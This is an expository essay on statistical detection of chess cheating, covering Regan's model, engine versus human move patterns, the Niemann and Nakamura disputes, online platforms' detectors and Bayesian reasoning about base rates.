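Regan and colleagues offer what they call a pessimistic explanation, which is that the player to move has the first chance to blunder. They found large mistakes on about 4% of human moves, and a rough calculation shows that this is enough. Suppose that each player in a level game has a 4% chance per move of blundering the game away, and that any other move keeps it level. Let $E$ be the expected score of the player to move. If that player avoids a blunder, it becomes the opponent's turn, and the opponent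 then expects $E$, leaving $1-E$ for the first player:

$$E = 0.96\,(1 - E)$$

This gives $E \approx 0.49$. The player to move expects 49% and the opponent 51%, a gap of 2 points.

An engine weakened until it blundered on 4% of its moves should show the same gap, because the calculation doesn't depend on the blunderer being human. The pattern is therefore probably no use for recognising a weakened engine. It separates humans from full-strength engines only because those engines hardly ever blunder.

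### Forcing play and freestyle teams

A forcing position leaves only one reasonable move. To measure how forcing the games were, Regan and colleagues used Regan's model to calculate how often an imaginary player of fixed rating would find the engine's first choice in each collection of positions. Because the player is always the same, a higher predicted rate means that the positions offered fewer reasonable alternatives.

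They compared the finals of three freestyle tournaments with games between engines from the same period, including programs that the freestyle teams commonly used. They also included a 2013 engine tournament, TCEC. These are the results for the first 60 moves of each game:

| Games | Number of games | Predicted match rate at 2500 | Predicted match rate at 3050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 129 | 54.9% | 65.7% |
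| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 84 | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 90 | 48.9% | 58.9% |

The freestyle games were more forcing than the engine games, and the differences exceed the margins of error. They also ended sooner, averaging fewer than six further moves after the cutoff, counting both sides, compared with about 30 in engine games. Regan and colleagues conclude that the human members of the teams brought the games to a crisis earlier than the engines would have. They describe ordinary human games as similarly forcing, although their tables cover only freestyle and engine play.

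This is the study's best evidence of a difference in style, because the two sides were close in strength. Over the first 60 moves, the freestyle teams played at a level corresponding to a rating of 3112, and engines from the same period at 3056. The teams' lead was not quite large enough to be conclusive, and it may not have lasted. In early results from a 2014 freestyle tournament, humans still made the games more forcing but no longer clearly improved on the engines' play.

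A chess cheat, like a freestyle player, chooses moves with a computer's help. If the comparison holds, a cheat could play far above human strength while still steering the game as a human would, and a test for computer style alone might miss the cheating.

The prediction is much less certain for a weakened engine. Such an engine should keep a strong engine's tendency to wait, since most of its moves are still a strong engine's moves. But its deliberate mistakes would often leave the opponent with one obvious reply, and the measure counts such positions as forcing. Finding out which effect is larger would require playing the games.

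### Choosing between equal moves

When an engine gives two moves exactly the same value, as often happens, Regan's basic model gives them the same probability. But Regan (2012), in *When is a Law “Natural”?*, reported that when players chose one of two tied moves, they picked the engine's first-listed move 58% of the time. With three tied moves, the split was 44%, 32% and 24%.

In his largest sample, players chose the first-listed move 38,048 times, which he gives as 58.26% of 55,306 cases. The percentage fits a total of 65,306, so one digit is probably a misprint. Neither the players' ratings nor the stage of the game made a visible difference. The preference held even among tied moves at least a full pawn worse than the best one, where his counts add up to 827 choices of the first-listed move out of 1,392, or 59%.

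Regan found the effect again in 2016 with newer engines. When two top moves differed by one centipawn, players who chose one of them chose the better one 53 to 55% of the time, yet when the moves were tied, they chose the first-listed one 57 to 59% of the time. He jokingly called this an ESP test because the players could not see the engine's list.

The explanation lies in how an engine builds the list. Suppose that it values two moves as follows (the numbers are invented):

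| Search depth (half-moves) | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| 15 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

After each round of searching, the engine sorts the moves by value to decide the order for the next round. Suppose move A is ahead of move B at depths 5 and 10, but the two are tied at depth 15. A stays first because the engine uses a stable sort, which leaves tied moves in their existing order. The first-listed of two tied moves is therefore usually the one that looked better at a shallow depth. A person who looks only a few moves ahead evaluates the moves roughly as the engine did in those earlier rounds, and so prefers A.

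Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* (2015), measured each move's "swing". At each search depth, they calculated how far the move trailed the best move, subtracted how far it trailed at the final depth, and summed these differences. A move that looks poor at first and good later has a large positive swing. In 16,315 two-way ties, the average swing was 1.48 for first-listed moves and 2.16 for second-listed moves. In three-way ties, the averages were 1.26, 2.04 and 2.65, so the third-listed moves, which people chose least often, were the ones whose merits took longest to appear.

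The effect is much bigger when moves are not tied. Players rated near 2700 found the engine's best move 72% of the time when its swing was below 1, but only 29% of the time in the group with the highest swing. Moves can also swing down, which makes them traps. Kramnik walked into one against Viswanathan Anand in the 2008 world championship match. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan's account of this work, shows that Stockfish rated Kramnik's capture favorably from a depth of 9 half-moves to 14, and found Anand's refutation only at 15. For each rating level, Regan and Biswas also calculated the average depth at which the engine began to rate its final choice above the player's mistake. This depth was close to zero for novices and rose steadily with rating, but even for the best players it was barely above 10, which an engine reaches in milliseconds.

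Swing also affects match counts such as Danailov's. Regan found that human players at every level match an engine 2 to 3% more often when it shows only one line, because moves that improve late in the search are then less likely to become the engine's first choice. A display setting can therefore make honest games look slightly more suspicious.

According to Regan, computers are "largely immune" to swing, especially when they search to a fixed depth, though his slides include no figure for this. A weakened engine's immunity probably depends on how it was weakened. An engine that searches deeply and then sometimes substitutes a worse move has already evaluated the late-rising moves at high depth, so it should find them much more often than a human of the same strength. An engine restricted to a shallow search would miss many of them, as people do, and might well also tend to choose the first-listed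 of two tied moves.

A test based on tied moves alone would need more than a hundred games. Telling a 58% preference from an even split with a z-score of 3 takes about 350 choices, and each player has roughly three ties for best move per game. The large gap for untied moves looks more promising.

### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines how people fare in positions that an engine rates as exactly equal. If that rating also held for human play, evenly matched opponents should score equally from these positions.

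Park took popular opening positions from games played on Lichess in October 2025 and kept those that Stockfish 18 evaluated within a tenth of a pawn of zero, as long as the evaluation changed little as the search went deeper. That left 1,661 positions, which players had reached 16.1 million times. For every game, Park predicted White's score from the players' ratings and the game's speed, then subtracted the prediction from the actual result. A position's skew is the average of these differences across its games.

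The typical skew was small, about two percentage points of White's score, and favoured White in some positions and Black in others. Only 71 positions had a skew of at least five percentage points, worth about 50 rating points, in the same direction in two separate groups of players.

Small skews can easily be noise, so Park's main concern was whether they would reappear. He split the accounts randomly into two groups, kept only games between members of the same group, and compared each position only with others from the same opening family. He then calculated how well the skews in one group predicted those in the other, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they carry over fully. The result was 0.69, which none of 1,000 random reshufflings came close to, and measurement noise is enough to explain why it was below 1. The skews also reappeared among players of different strengths,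 and the October skews predicted those of June 2026 at 0.90. When Park used only June games between accounts absent from the October data, the value was 1.01.

Move times also showed the difference. In the 71 positions with large skews, players on the favoured side took about 2.5 seconds to move, adjusted for the speed of the game, and players on the other side took 4.2. In similar positions with little skew, players took 3.2.

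The skew is real, but its cause is not settled. One side may have the harder task. Alternatively, the players who choose a line may have studied it at home, which would explain both their better results and their faster moves. Park says his data cannot separate these explanations, and he plans an experiment that assigns positions to players at random. About three-quarters of the data came from blitz, so slow tournament games may be different.

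Park did not study games between engines. If the skew comes from human preparation, there is no reason to expect a weakened engine to reproduce it. If it comes from difficulty, the engine might reproduce part of it, because random mistakes do more damage to a side that has only one good move. Park found that positions with large skews were more likely than others to depend on a single move. But some were quiet positions with no immediate tactics, where a weakened engine would probably score about equally with either colour, although people did not.

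## The Niemann dispute and what online platforms can see

On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, while playing Black in the third round of the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen had gone 53 games without a loss. He withdrew from the tournament the next day and posted a clip of a football manager saying that he would be in big trouble if he spoke, which many people took as an accusation of cheating. The same day Chess.com, a large online chess site, closed Niemann's account and withdrew his invitation to a tournament with a million-dollar prize fund.

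Niemann then said in an interview that he had cheated online at 12 and 16 but never over the board (in person). Two weeks later Carlsen resigned an online game against him after playing one move. On 27 September Carlsen wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

Chess.com published its findings in early October. Later that month Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura for 100 million dollars. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura criticises FIDE’s anti-cheating measures at Candidates tournament* (2026). The parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann back onto the site, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their St. Louis game.

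People often conflated claims backed by very different amounts of evidence. Niemann admits to some online cheating at 12 and 16. Chess.com alleges that he cheated online much more than that, up to the age of 17. Nobody has produced proof that he cheated over the board, against Carlsen or anyone else.

### What Regan tested

Kenneth Regan monitored the Sinquefield Cup every day and found nothing amiss, according to *Cheating at Chess* (Lipton, 2022). He also analysed all of Niemann's games from the previous two years, online and over the board. On 20 September ChessBase (2022) reported that he had found no reason to suspect cheating in them. Regan had compared Niemann's moves with what his model predicts for a player of his rating. The results formed a bell curve, with some good tournaments and some bad ones, as an honest player's should.

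Niemann's win at the Capablanca Memorial had attracted particular suspicion, and an unnamed grandmaster called a video about it "pretty damning". Regan found that Niemann's error rate there was almost exactly what his rating predicted, but that his opponents had played worse than expected, which can let a player win a tournament without playing above his strength. Amateurs had also compared tournaments with and without a live broadcast, since an accomplice elsewhere would need to see the moves. Regan did not separate the two kinds, arguing that broadcast games are easier to obtain and therefore over-represented in his data, which still looked normal.

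A normal result is much better evidence against heavy cheating than against occasional cheating. Regan told TIME that, as a general rule, he could catch someone who cheated three times a game over nine games. A rough calculation with invented figures shows why less frequent cheating would be harder to catch. Suppose a player makes 30 testable moves per game, with a 55% chance of matching the engine on each, and gets help on three moves per game that he would have found only 20% of the time. Over nine games, the help adds about 22 matches to an expected 149, which gives a z-score of about 2.6. With help on one move per game, the z-score is only about 0.9, and many honest players score higher.

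A cheat may need help with only one move, though. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, estimated that being told once per game whether a sacrifice works could be worth 150 rating points. Regan agreed in a comment on Lipton's post. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, said he took Regan's calculations with "a large grain of salt" because he knew of a cheat they had failed to catch. Regan accepted that his test is not very sensitive but disputed Caruana's claim that it had "exonerated" the player.

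### Chess.com's case about the online games

Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) lists the events in which the company believes Niemann probably cheated. These events include 112 games in total, although McGourty (2022), in *Chess.com release 72-page Hans Niemann report*, counted 102. The games come from prize tournaments in 2015 and 2017, a team league in early 2020, and further tournaments and private matches between April and August 2020. Niemann was streaming during 25 of them. He had said he never cheated while streaming, and never for prize money after the age of 12.

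Niemann was 13 during the 2017 tournament and turned 17 on 20 June 2020, so 43 of the listed games also fall outside the ages he admitted to. Some of the dates are doubtful, however. In a letter to Niemann a month earlier, Chess.com dated matches against Daniel Naroditsky and David Paravyan to late July, but its table dates them to April and June. Unless these were different matches, one of the documents is wrong.

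The main statistic is the Strength Score, which runs from 0 to 150 and measures how closely a player's moves match those an engine ranks highest. Chess.com does not publish the exact calculation. The score does not take the player's rating into account, but analysts compare it with the player's past performance and with similar players.

| Play | Strength Score |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 125–150 |
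| Highest measured for humans over several games | about 100 |
| Grandmasters who confessed to cheating online | 69.9–103.3 |
| Niemann over the board, slow games, 2022 | 90.9 |
| Niemann against Krikor Mekhitarian, online, June 2020 | 85.6 |
| Niemann against Benjamin Bok, online, August 2020 | 62.9 |

Niemann's allegedly assisted games scored lower than his later over-the-board games, probably because people play less accurately when they have less time. He started each online game with three minutes, or ten in the team league, and had hours for the over-the-board games. The useful comparison is therefore with honest players of similar strength in equally fast games. The report has no table of their scores, so an outsider can't tell how unusual 62.9 or 85.6 is.

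Chess.com treats a strong player's high score as a reason to investigate further. Its analysts, some of them grandmasters, then review each move and how the player used his time. Chess.com also says that after it closed Niemann's account in 2020, he told its chief chess officer, Danny Rensch, in a call that he had cheated. It reproduces later messages in which, it says, he acknowledged this, but he never sent the written admission it had asked for.

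Confessions are a less reliable check on the detector than they seem, because an innocent player who wants to get back onto the site also has a reason to confess. When Chess.com wrote to another grandmaster, it gave him 72 hours to acknowledge what he had done and raised the possibility of a new account, without publicity. The grandmaster, who was among the world's top 100, volunteered that he had cheated in only five games of the event. A Chess.com employee noted that this more or less matched the company's own review, and that agreement is better evidence than the confession alone.

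### What Chess.com found over the board

Chess.com also applied the Strength Score to Niemann's over-the-board games, but the *Hans Niemann Report* gives little support to the claim that he cheated in them. His score since the start of 2022 ranked sixth among 13 players in games against opponents rated above 2500. The distribution of his scores from individual games had a single hump, whereas that of a player who cheated only sometimes might have two. He also had fewer near-perfect games than most comparable players. Chess.com concluded that it had no concrete evidence of over-the-board cheating, but added that it had built its system for faster online games and had no move times for the over-the-board ones.

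The company did find Niemann's rise extraordinary. His yearly Strength Score climbed from 67.8 in 2014 to 90.9 in 2022, a faster gain than that of any of the 11 other young players in its table. But all 12 players started between 67.8 and 86.0 and finished between 88.9 and 92.1, so Niemann, who started lowest, was almost bound to have the fastest gain. He also became a grandmaster at 17, later than any other player under 25 in the world's top 50, which is unusual but is very weak evidence on whether he had computer help.

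At the Sinquefield Cup, Niemann's score fell from 97.2 in the first three rounds to 86.3 in the last six, after the organisers delayed the broadcast by 15 minutes. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave's score also fell, by 7.1, while Alireza Firouzja's rose by 12.7. Chess.com advised against drawing any conclusion from so few games with so many other factors involved, which seems right.

### Why the two analyses could differ

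Niemann's lawsuit invoked Regan's work against Chess.com. Regan largely endorsed the company's report, so he complained to TIME that the suit had "overstretched" his statements. The two analyses covered mostly different games. Chess.com's list ends with a game from 11 August 2020, and Regan's two-year period began that September. Chess.com knew of no evidence that Niemann had cheated online after August 2020. Chess.com quotes Regan as believing that Niemann cheated in the 2015 and 2017 tournaments and in numerous matches against professionals in 2020.

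The two methods could give different results even on the same games. Regan starts from a player's official over-the-board rating. *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions* describes how he adapts his model to a fast online tournament. He trains the formulas on over-the-board blitz from 2019, estimates how much young players improved while their ratings were frozen, and subtracts 60 rating points for a shorter time allowance. An error in any of these steps shifts the z-score. Chess.com can avoid some of these errors by comparing a player with his earlier games on the site, but the result then depends on whether he played those games honestly.

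The choice of games also matters. Chess.com suspects 12 of Niemann's 32 games in the 2020 team league. Suppose those 12 games alone gave a z-score of 4, and that he played the other 20 exactly as predicted. Adding the 20 games leaves the excess of matches unchanged but raises the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{32/12}$, or about 1.63, so z falls to about 2.4. Both calculations are correct, but the higher score is fair only if the 12 games were selected for a reason other than the quality of the moves. Otherwise it has the same problem as choosing Feller's four best games out of nine.

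### The engine-correlation charts

The most popular charts used a different statistic, the "engine correlation" from Let's Check, a feature of ChessBase's software that pools the engine analysis its users upload. This is the percentage of a player's moves in a game that match the engines' choices. Several of Niemann's games scored 100%, which people presented as proof that he had cheated.

A move can count as a match if it agrees with any one of many engines, which makes a perfect score more likely. Suppose a player has a 55% chance of matching one particular engine on each of 25 moves. If the moves are independent, he will match on all 25 about once in three million games. If counting several engines raises his chance on each move to 75%, he will match on all 25 about once in 1,300 games, and a professional could well play that many in a career.

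Adding an engine can create new matches but never remove existing ones, so a game's correlation can only stay the same or rise as more users analyse it. Many people analysed Niemann's games after September 2022, which made it unfair to compare his values with those of players whose games attracted less attention. Danailov gained a smaller advantage of the same kind in 2006 when he switched from one version of Fritz to another.

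Chess.com examined the claims about "100%" games and concluded that neither the method nor the tools met its standard. When it did its own count of near-perfect games, it used the same score for every player and left out known opening moves and some simple endgames.

### Clocks and browser windows

An online site records how long a player takes over every move. People usually recapture a piece at once and think longer when the choice is hard. Someone who types every position into an engine may take the same few seconds over both kinds of move. The average time per move won't show this, so an investigator has to look at how the time varies with the difficulty of the move.

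The same reasoning can apply over the board. Chess.com's report quotes the grandmaster Maxim Dlugy on Borislav Ivanov, the Bulgarian player whom Regan's test had flagged. Ivanov once spent ten seconds on a knight move that, in Dlugy's opinion, needed five to ten minutes. Dlugy added that a stronger cheat would know when to pretend to think. An honest player may also make a strong move quickly, having prepared it at home, found it during the opponent's turn, or been short of time.

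Sites can also detect when a player switches to another window, which Chess.com calls toggling. In its letter to Niemann, the company claimed that he played much better when he toggled during his moves than when he did not. This could be strong evidence because it compares a player with himself, so an inaccurate rating doesn't matter. But a player might switch windows mostly during long thinks, which tend to produce better moves. A fair comparison would have to match the positions for difficulty and thinking time, and Chess.com's letter gives no figures. Tracking toggling can also miss players who cheat with a phone, since they don't need to switch windows.

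### Irwin and Kaladin

Lichess has published the code of two of its cheat detectors. The first, *irwin*, has Stockfish analyse a player's games and then passes the analysis to a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The network's inputs include the moves and the time spent on them. The second, *Kaladin*, uses a type of neural network first developed for images and works on Insights, the statistics that Lichess compiles about each player's games. Both programs produce a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the player looks more like a cheat.

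A contributor to the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?* explains that Irwin is meant to detect play typical of engines, and Kaladin play that is untypical of players. Kaladin's approach helps with cheats who use an engine sparingly, such as someone rated 1500 who suddenly plays like a 2300 for an afternoon. That play is unusual for a 1500 even though it doesn't resemble an engine's.

The training labels come from Lichess's own decisions about which accounts belong to cheats. Moderators made many of those decisions, so the networks partly learn to reproduce moderators' judgments, including their mistakes. Moderators also use the networks' scores when they review new accounts. If a moderator marks an account because of a high score, and that account later becomes a training example, the network is trained partly on its own output. Neither program seems to have a published false-positive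 rate. Anyone can inspect the code, but measuring how often it is wrong requires games whose true labels are known. One way to get them would be to ask volunteers to play some games with an engine and some without.

### Account closures and unknown error rates

Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for cheating and related violations in June 2026, according to its monthly update, *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). Eighteen belonged to players with a title such as master or grandmaster. The site closed 163,856 accounts in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026) and 21,404 in October 2021 (*Chess.com Month in Review*, 2021).

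The site is much larger now and its detection rules have changed, so the sevenfold increase since then does not mean that cheating is seven times as common. In January 2026 Chess.com closed the accounts of 0.52% of its active users, up from 0.48% in December, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). This figure leaves out cheaters Chess.com missed and includes any honest players whose accounts it closed by mistake, so it is not the base rate of cheating either.

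*Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* reports that automated rules accounted for 85% of Chess.com's account closures in mid-2025. Nearly 40% of the closed accounts were at most two weeks old, so the company had started to screen new players more often. The median account had played 52 games before its closure, down from 63 in December 2024. By November 2025 the automated share had reached 90%, according to *Titled Review Process Explained*. Titled players' cases go to a committee of eight analysts instead, and Chess.com closes an account only if the vote is unanimous. The unanimity rule protects honest players, but less than eight independent opinions would, because the analysts work from the same data and discuss the difficult cases.

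The biggest recent change is in what the company can observe. Since September 2025 everyone in its prize tournaments has had to use Proctor, monitoring software that records video and sound and normally requires two cameras. This helps catch players who consult a phone beside the keyboard. Korley reports in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* that account closures in these events fell by half. Players could be cheating less, cheating elsewhere, or avoiding the cameras. The November *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports that all but a couple of the 16 titled players Chess.com banned that month had cheated in ordinary games outside prize events. That fits the first two explanations better than the third, but it can't rule the third out, because undetected cheats aren't counted.

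Chess.com's error rates are not public. The company says in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* that its system uses more than 100 gameplay factors and produces "a very small number of false positives". It keeps the methods secret so that cheats cannot learn to evade them. Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai examined the algorithms in 2016 and confirmed that they worked as intended, and the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020. Both reviews came before the recent changes.

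The appeals record is the closest thing to an error rate. In the first three months of 2025, Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. Most people never appealed, and Chess.com itself judged the appeals. If 1% of the closures were mistakes, Chess.com shut out more than 3,000 honest players in those three months, but the published figures can't show whether that happened.

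## Nakamura's winning streak and the problem of rare results

In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, whom Topalov's team had accused of cheating in 2006, wrote on his Chess.com blog about a run of 46 online blitz games, of which Hikaru Nakamura had won 45 and drawn one. Kramnik insinuated that such an improbable run might not be honest. Nakamura answered that he had played more than 3,500 games on the site and that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 of them.

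Chess.com's fair-play team produced nearly two thousand reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating, according to Turk and Polson. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number of reports doesn't show how likely the team was to notice occasional help. But Kramnik's argument was about Nakamura's results rather than his moves, and anyone can estimate how rare those results were.

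### How rare was the streak?

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, give Nakamura's online rating as 3300 and, following Kramnik, his opponents' average as 2933. Under the Elo formula, that gap implies an expected score of 0.89 per game, or 41 points from 46 games. Nakamura scored 45.5. If each game is treated as either won or not won, the standard deviation is about two games, so he finished about two standard deviations above expectation. On these figures, an honest player would do at least this well in about three of every hundred 46-game runs.

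Kramnik's table made the run look more extraordinary by giving Nakamura a performance rating of 3627. A performance rating is roughly the rating at which a player would be expected to get the score they actually got. It isn't clear how Kramnik calculated his figure, and performance ratings become very unstable near a perfect score. By the Elo formula, 45.5 out of 46 gives a rating 784 points above the opponents' average, while 45 out of 46 gives one 661 points above it. A half-point difference in one game therefore changes the performance rating by more than 120 points, and a perfect score has no finite performance rating.

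### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even a correct figure for the rarity of a result gives only the probability of the result if the player was honest, $P(\text{result} \mid \text{honest})$. An investigator wants the probability that the player was honest, given the result, $P(\text{honest} \mid \text{result})$. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

Maharaj and colleagues compare Kramnik's argument with the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million. That number was wrong because it treated the deaths as independent events, but even a correct number would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent. It is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two children, so the court needed to compare how likely the two explanations were.

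The same comparison can be made for Regan's test, in which honest players reach a z-score of 4 once in 31,574 performances. Suppose organisers test 100,000 honest performances and 10 by cheats, a base rate of about one in 10,000, and the test catches every cheat. About three honest performances would reach a score of 4 by chance, so the organisers would flag about 13 players, 10 of them guilty. A flagged player would therefore have about a 76% chance of being guilty and a 24% chance of being innocent. Someone who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would put the chance of innocence at 1 in 31,574.

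The same score is much stronger evidence of cheating online, where cheating is far more common. If one player in 100 cheats, there are about 1,000 assisted performances for every 100,000 honest ones. The test still flags about three honest players, but it also flags about 1,000 cheats, so a flagged player has a 99.7% chance of being guilty.

These calculations assume that the test never misses a cheat, which is far too generous. The table shows the probability that a flagged player is guilty when this assumption changes:

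| Base rate | Score of 4, test catches every cheat | Score of 4, test catches one cheat in ten | Score of 5, test catches one cheat in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 24% | 97.2% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 86% | 39% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.97% |

Regan divides the odds against the score by the odds against cheating, a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers as the table's first column of percentages. For in-person chess, 30,000 divided by 10,000 gives 3 to 1 odds of guilt, which he considers insufficient. For online chess, 30,000 divided by 100 gives 300 to 1, which is enough to meet the standard of "comfortable satisfaction" as he interprets it.

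He also argues that the test's power does not affect the odds. Among 30,000 online players, of whom 2% cheat, there are 600 cheats and about one honest player with a score of 4, so the odds are 600 to 1 that a player with that score cheated. If the test catches only a tenth of the cheats, Regan says, the honest player's chance of scoring 4 generally falls to a tenth as well, so the odds stay the same. This looks like a mistake. Regan calibrates his scores so that honest players follow the bell curve, and about one in 31,574 of them will reach 4 however many cheats the test misses. The odds should therefore fall to 60 to 1, a probability of about 98.4%, which is below his minimum of 99%.

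### The estimate of 99.6%

Maharaj and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Nakamura's streak. Let $I$ stand for innocence, $G$ for guilt and $E$ for the evidence, here the 45 wins in 46 games. Bayes' rule gives the odds of innocence after the evidence:

$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

For the prior odds, $P(I)/P(G)$, they use a remark by Viswanathan Anand that about one in 10,000 cheats online. For the probability of the streak in honest play, they give Nakamura the same chance of winning every game, 0.8916, and count the 46 places where the one game he didn't win could fall:

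$$P(E \mid I) = 46 \times 0.8916^{45} \times 0.1084 \approx 0.029$$

They assume that a cheat would certainly produce the streak, so $P(E \mid G)$ is 1. With the slightly more exact figure of 0.0286, the odds of innocence are 286 to 1, a probability of 99.65%.

Most of that confidence comes from Anand's remark, which implies a 99.99% chance that Nakamura is innocent before anyone looks at the streak. The streak is evidence against Nakamura, but it raises the probability of guilt only from 0.01% to 0.35%.

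The answer depends heavily on the prior. With one cheat in 500, Maharaj and colleagues calculate a 93.5% probability of innocence. Base rates of one in 100 and one in 50, both within Regan's range for online play, would give 74% and 58%. Turk and Polson call the 99.6% estimate robust across plausible base rates, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. But a base rate for all online players may be much too high for Nakamura, who can beat most opponents without help and has a reputation to lose. Nobody has measured the rate for players like him. Anand's figure was only a remark, and since he went on to mention "millions of games", he may have meant one game in 10,000 rather than one player.

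The figure of 0.0286 is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on treating all 46 opponents as if they had the average rating. If half were rated 2733 and half 3133, the average would be the same, but Nakamura would have a 96% chance of beating each weaker opponent and only a 72% chance of beating each stronger one. The probability of 45 wins would then drop to about 0.0024. With Anand's prior, the chance of innocence would still be 96%, but with a prior of one cheat in 500 it would be only 54%. Maharaj and colleagues consider unequal opponents, but only with winning chances between 85% and 90%, where the differences hardly affect the result.

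They also treat the expected score as the chance of winning, although part of an expected score comes from draws. This makes the streak look more likely than it was. They argue that other simplifications make it look less likely. A strong blitz player can win a bad position when the opponent runs out of time, and an opponent who has just lost several games may become frustrated and play worse.

The assumption about $P(E \mid G)$ is unfair to Nakamura. A cheat who wanted to avoid suspicion would be unlikely to win 45 games out of 46 every time. If a cheat did so in one run out of five, the odds of innocence would be five times as high, and with a base rate of one in 100 the probability of innocence would rise from 74% to 93%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, and it is safer to conclude that the streak is weak evidence of cheating.

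Another analysis, *Probabilities of streaks in online chess* by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal, became part of a disciplinary case against Kramnik. The experts in that case concluded that Nakamura's streaks were fully consistent with normal human play, according to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026). Two of them, Regan and the ratings analyst Jeff Sonas, endorsed Rosenthal's method and conclusions and rejected Kramnik's criticisms. Their support carries some weight, but such a calculation still needs a winning chance for every game, and inaccurate online ratings would distort the result. In a useful independent check, the grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found their streaks within normal statistical variation.

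### Searching for something odd

Nakamura's complaint about cherry-picking also deserves more credit than Maharaj and colleagues give it. Kramnik had thousands of games available and drew attention to an exceptional run of 46, so the relevant question is how often an honest player would have at least one such run. Maharaj and colleagues say the complaint violates the likelihood principle, under which the meaning of the data doesn't depend on the rule for when to stop collecting them. But Kramnik's choice was about which games to highlight, not when to stop collecting them.

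By a rough estimate, such a run would almost always appear somewhere in Nakamura's 3,500 games. They contain 76 separate blocks of 46. If each block has a 2.9% chance of containing exactly 45 wins, about two of them should do so, and the chance of at least one is 89%. Kramnik could also start counting at any game, which gives him many more chances to find such a run. But the estimate again depends on the opponents. With the uneven opposition in the earlier example, the chance of finding one among the 76 blocks is only about one in six.

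*Littlewood's Law* (Regan, 2013) takes the name for this effect from the mathematician John Littlewood, who called any event with odds of a million to one a miracle. People notice something about once a second, so a person alert for most of the day should see roughly one miracle a month. Regan also compares players to marbles. Drawing an exceptionally shiny marble from a bag of a hundred takes luck, but someone who spills the whole bag onto a carpet will probably notice the shiniest one straight away.

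Chess fans look at tournaments in much the same way. Regan counts about 1,000 performances a week, so on average one honest player a week reaches a z-score of about 3.1. Because good moves usually bring good results, that player is likely to be the one everybody is talking about. Even a score of 4 turns up by chance about every seven months. If a low-rated player does surprisingly well at a 100-player tournament and a test gives a score of 2.5, Regan says the right response is to do "absolutely nothing".

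A single player's career also gives an investigator many chances to find a rare result. A professional who enters a tournament every two months for 25 years plays in 150 of them. Even if the player is honest, there is a 78% chance that at least one of those performances will look like a 1-in-100 event.

This changes the base-rate calculation. Suppose again that one player in 10,000 cheats and that the test catches him, but that the investigator now tests 150 tournaments for each player and flags anyone who reaches a score of 4 even once. About 47 honest players will do so by chance. The cheat is then one of 48 flagged players, so the probability that a flagged player is guilty falls from 76% to about 2%. Testing more players once each would leave the probability at 76%, although it would put more innocent people under suspicion.

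Regan accounts for searching through many results mainly by using a threshold of 5 standard deviations, which corresponds to odds of about 3.5 million to 1 and so allows for a large number of searches. He also separates screening from judgment. His quick screening test scores players on a scale where 50 is normal for their rating and each standard deviation is 5 points. It issues alerts at 65, 70 and 75, but he does not treat these as formal statistical findings.

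The supporting evidence that Regan accepts alongside a lower score can also be statistical. An online site might calculate one z-score from the quality of a player's moves and another from clicks, window changes and move times. If the two are independent and equally important, Regan combines them as

$$z = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two scores of 3.5 then combine to give 4.95, which an honest player would reach about once in 2.7 million tries. But if window changes and good moves both come from long thinks, the two scores are not independent, and the formula counts the long thinks twice.

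Searching for oddities can also weaken the supporting evidence. Regan describes a player with a z-score of 3.29 who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather. An honest player has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of scoring that high, and Regan guesses that perhaps ten players a year dress like that, so the combination should occur in an honest player only once in 200 years. But an investigator with a list of ten such oddities would wrongly suspect an honest player once in 20 years. Regan had better evidence in this case. His improved 2019 model gave some scores above 5, and the overall score rose above 6 when more of the player's games turned up. Those additional games were a much fairer test because they had played no part in raising the suspicion.

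### FIDE's ruling on Kramnik

Kramnik went on to publish statistics about many other players. In May 2024 he listed twelve leading players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays", a play on Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament. He also posted repeatedly about the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who died in October 2025. FIDE's management board filed a complaint about Kramnik with the federation's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission that November, and FIDE's Fair Play Commission filed another in December. The Fair Play Commission mentioned Naroditsky's death for context, "without implying causation". Regan had found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's or Nakamura's Titled Tuesday games.

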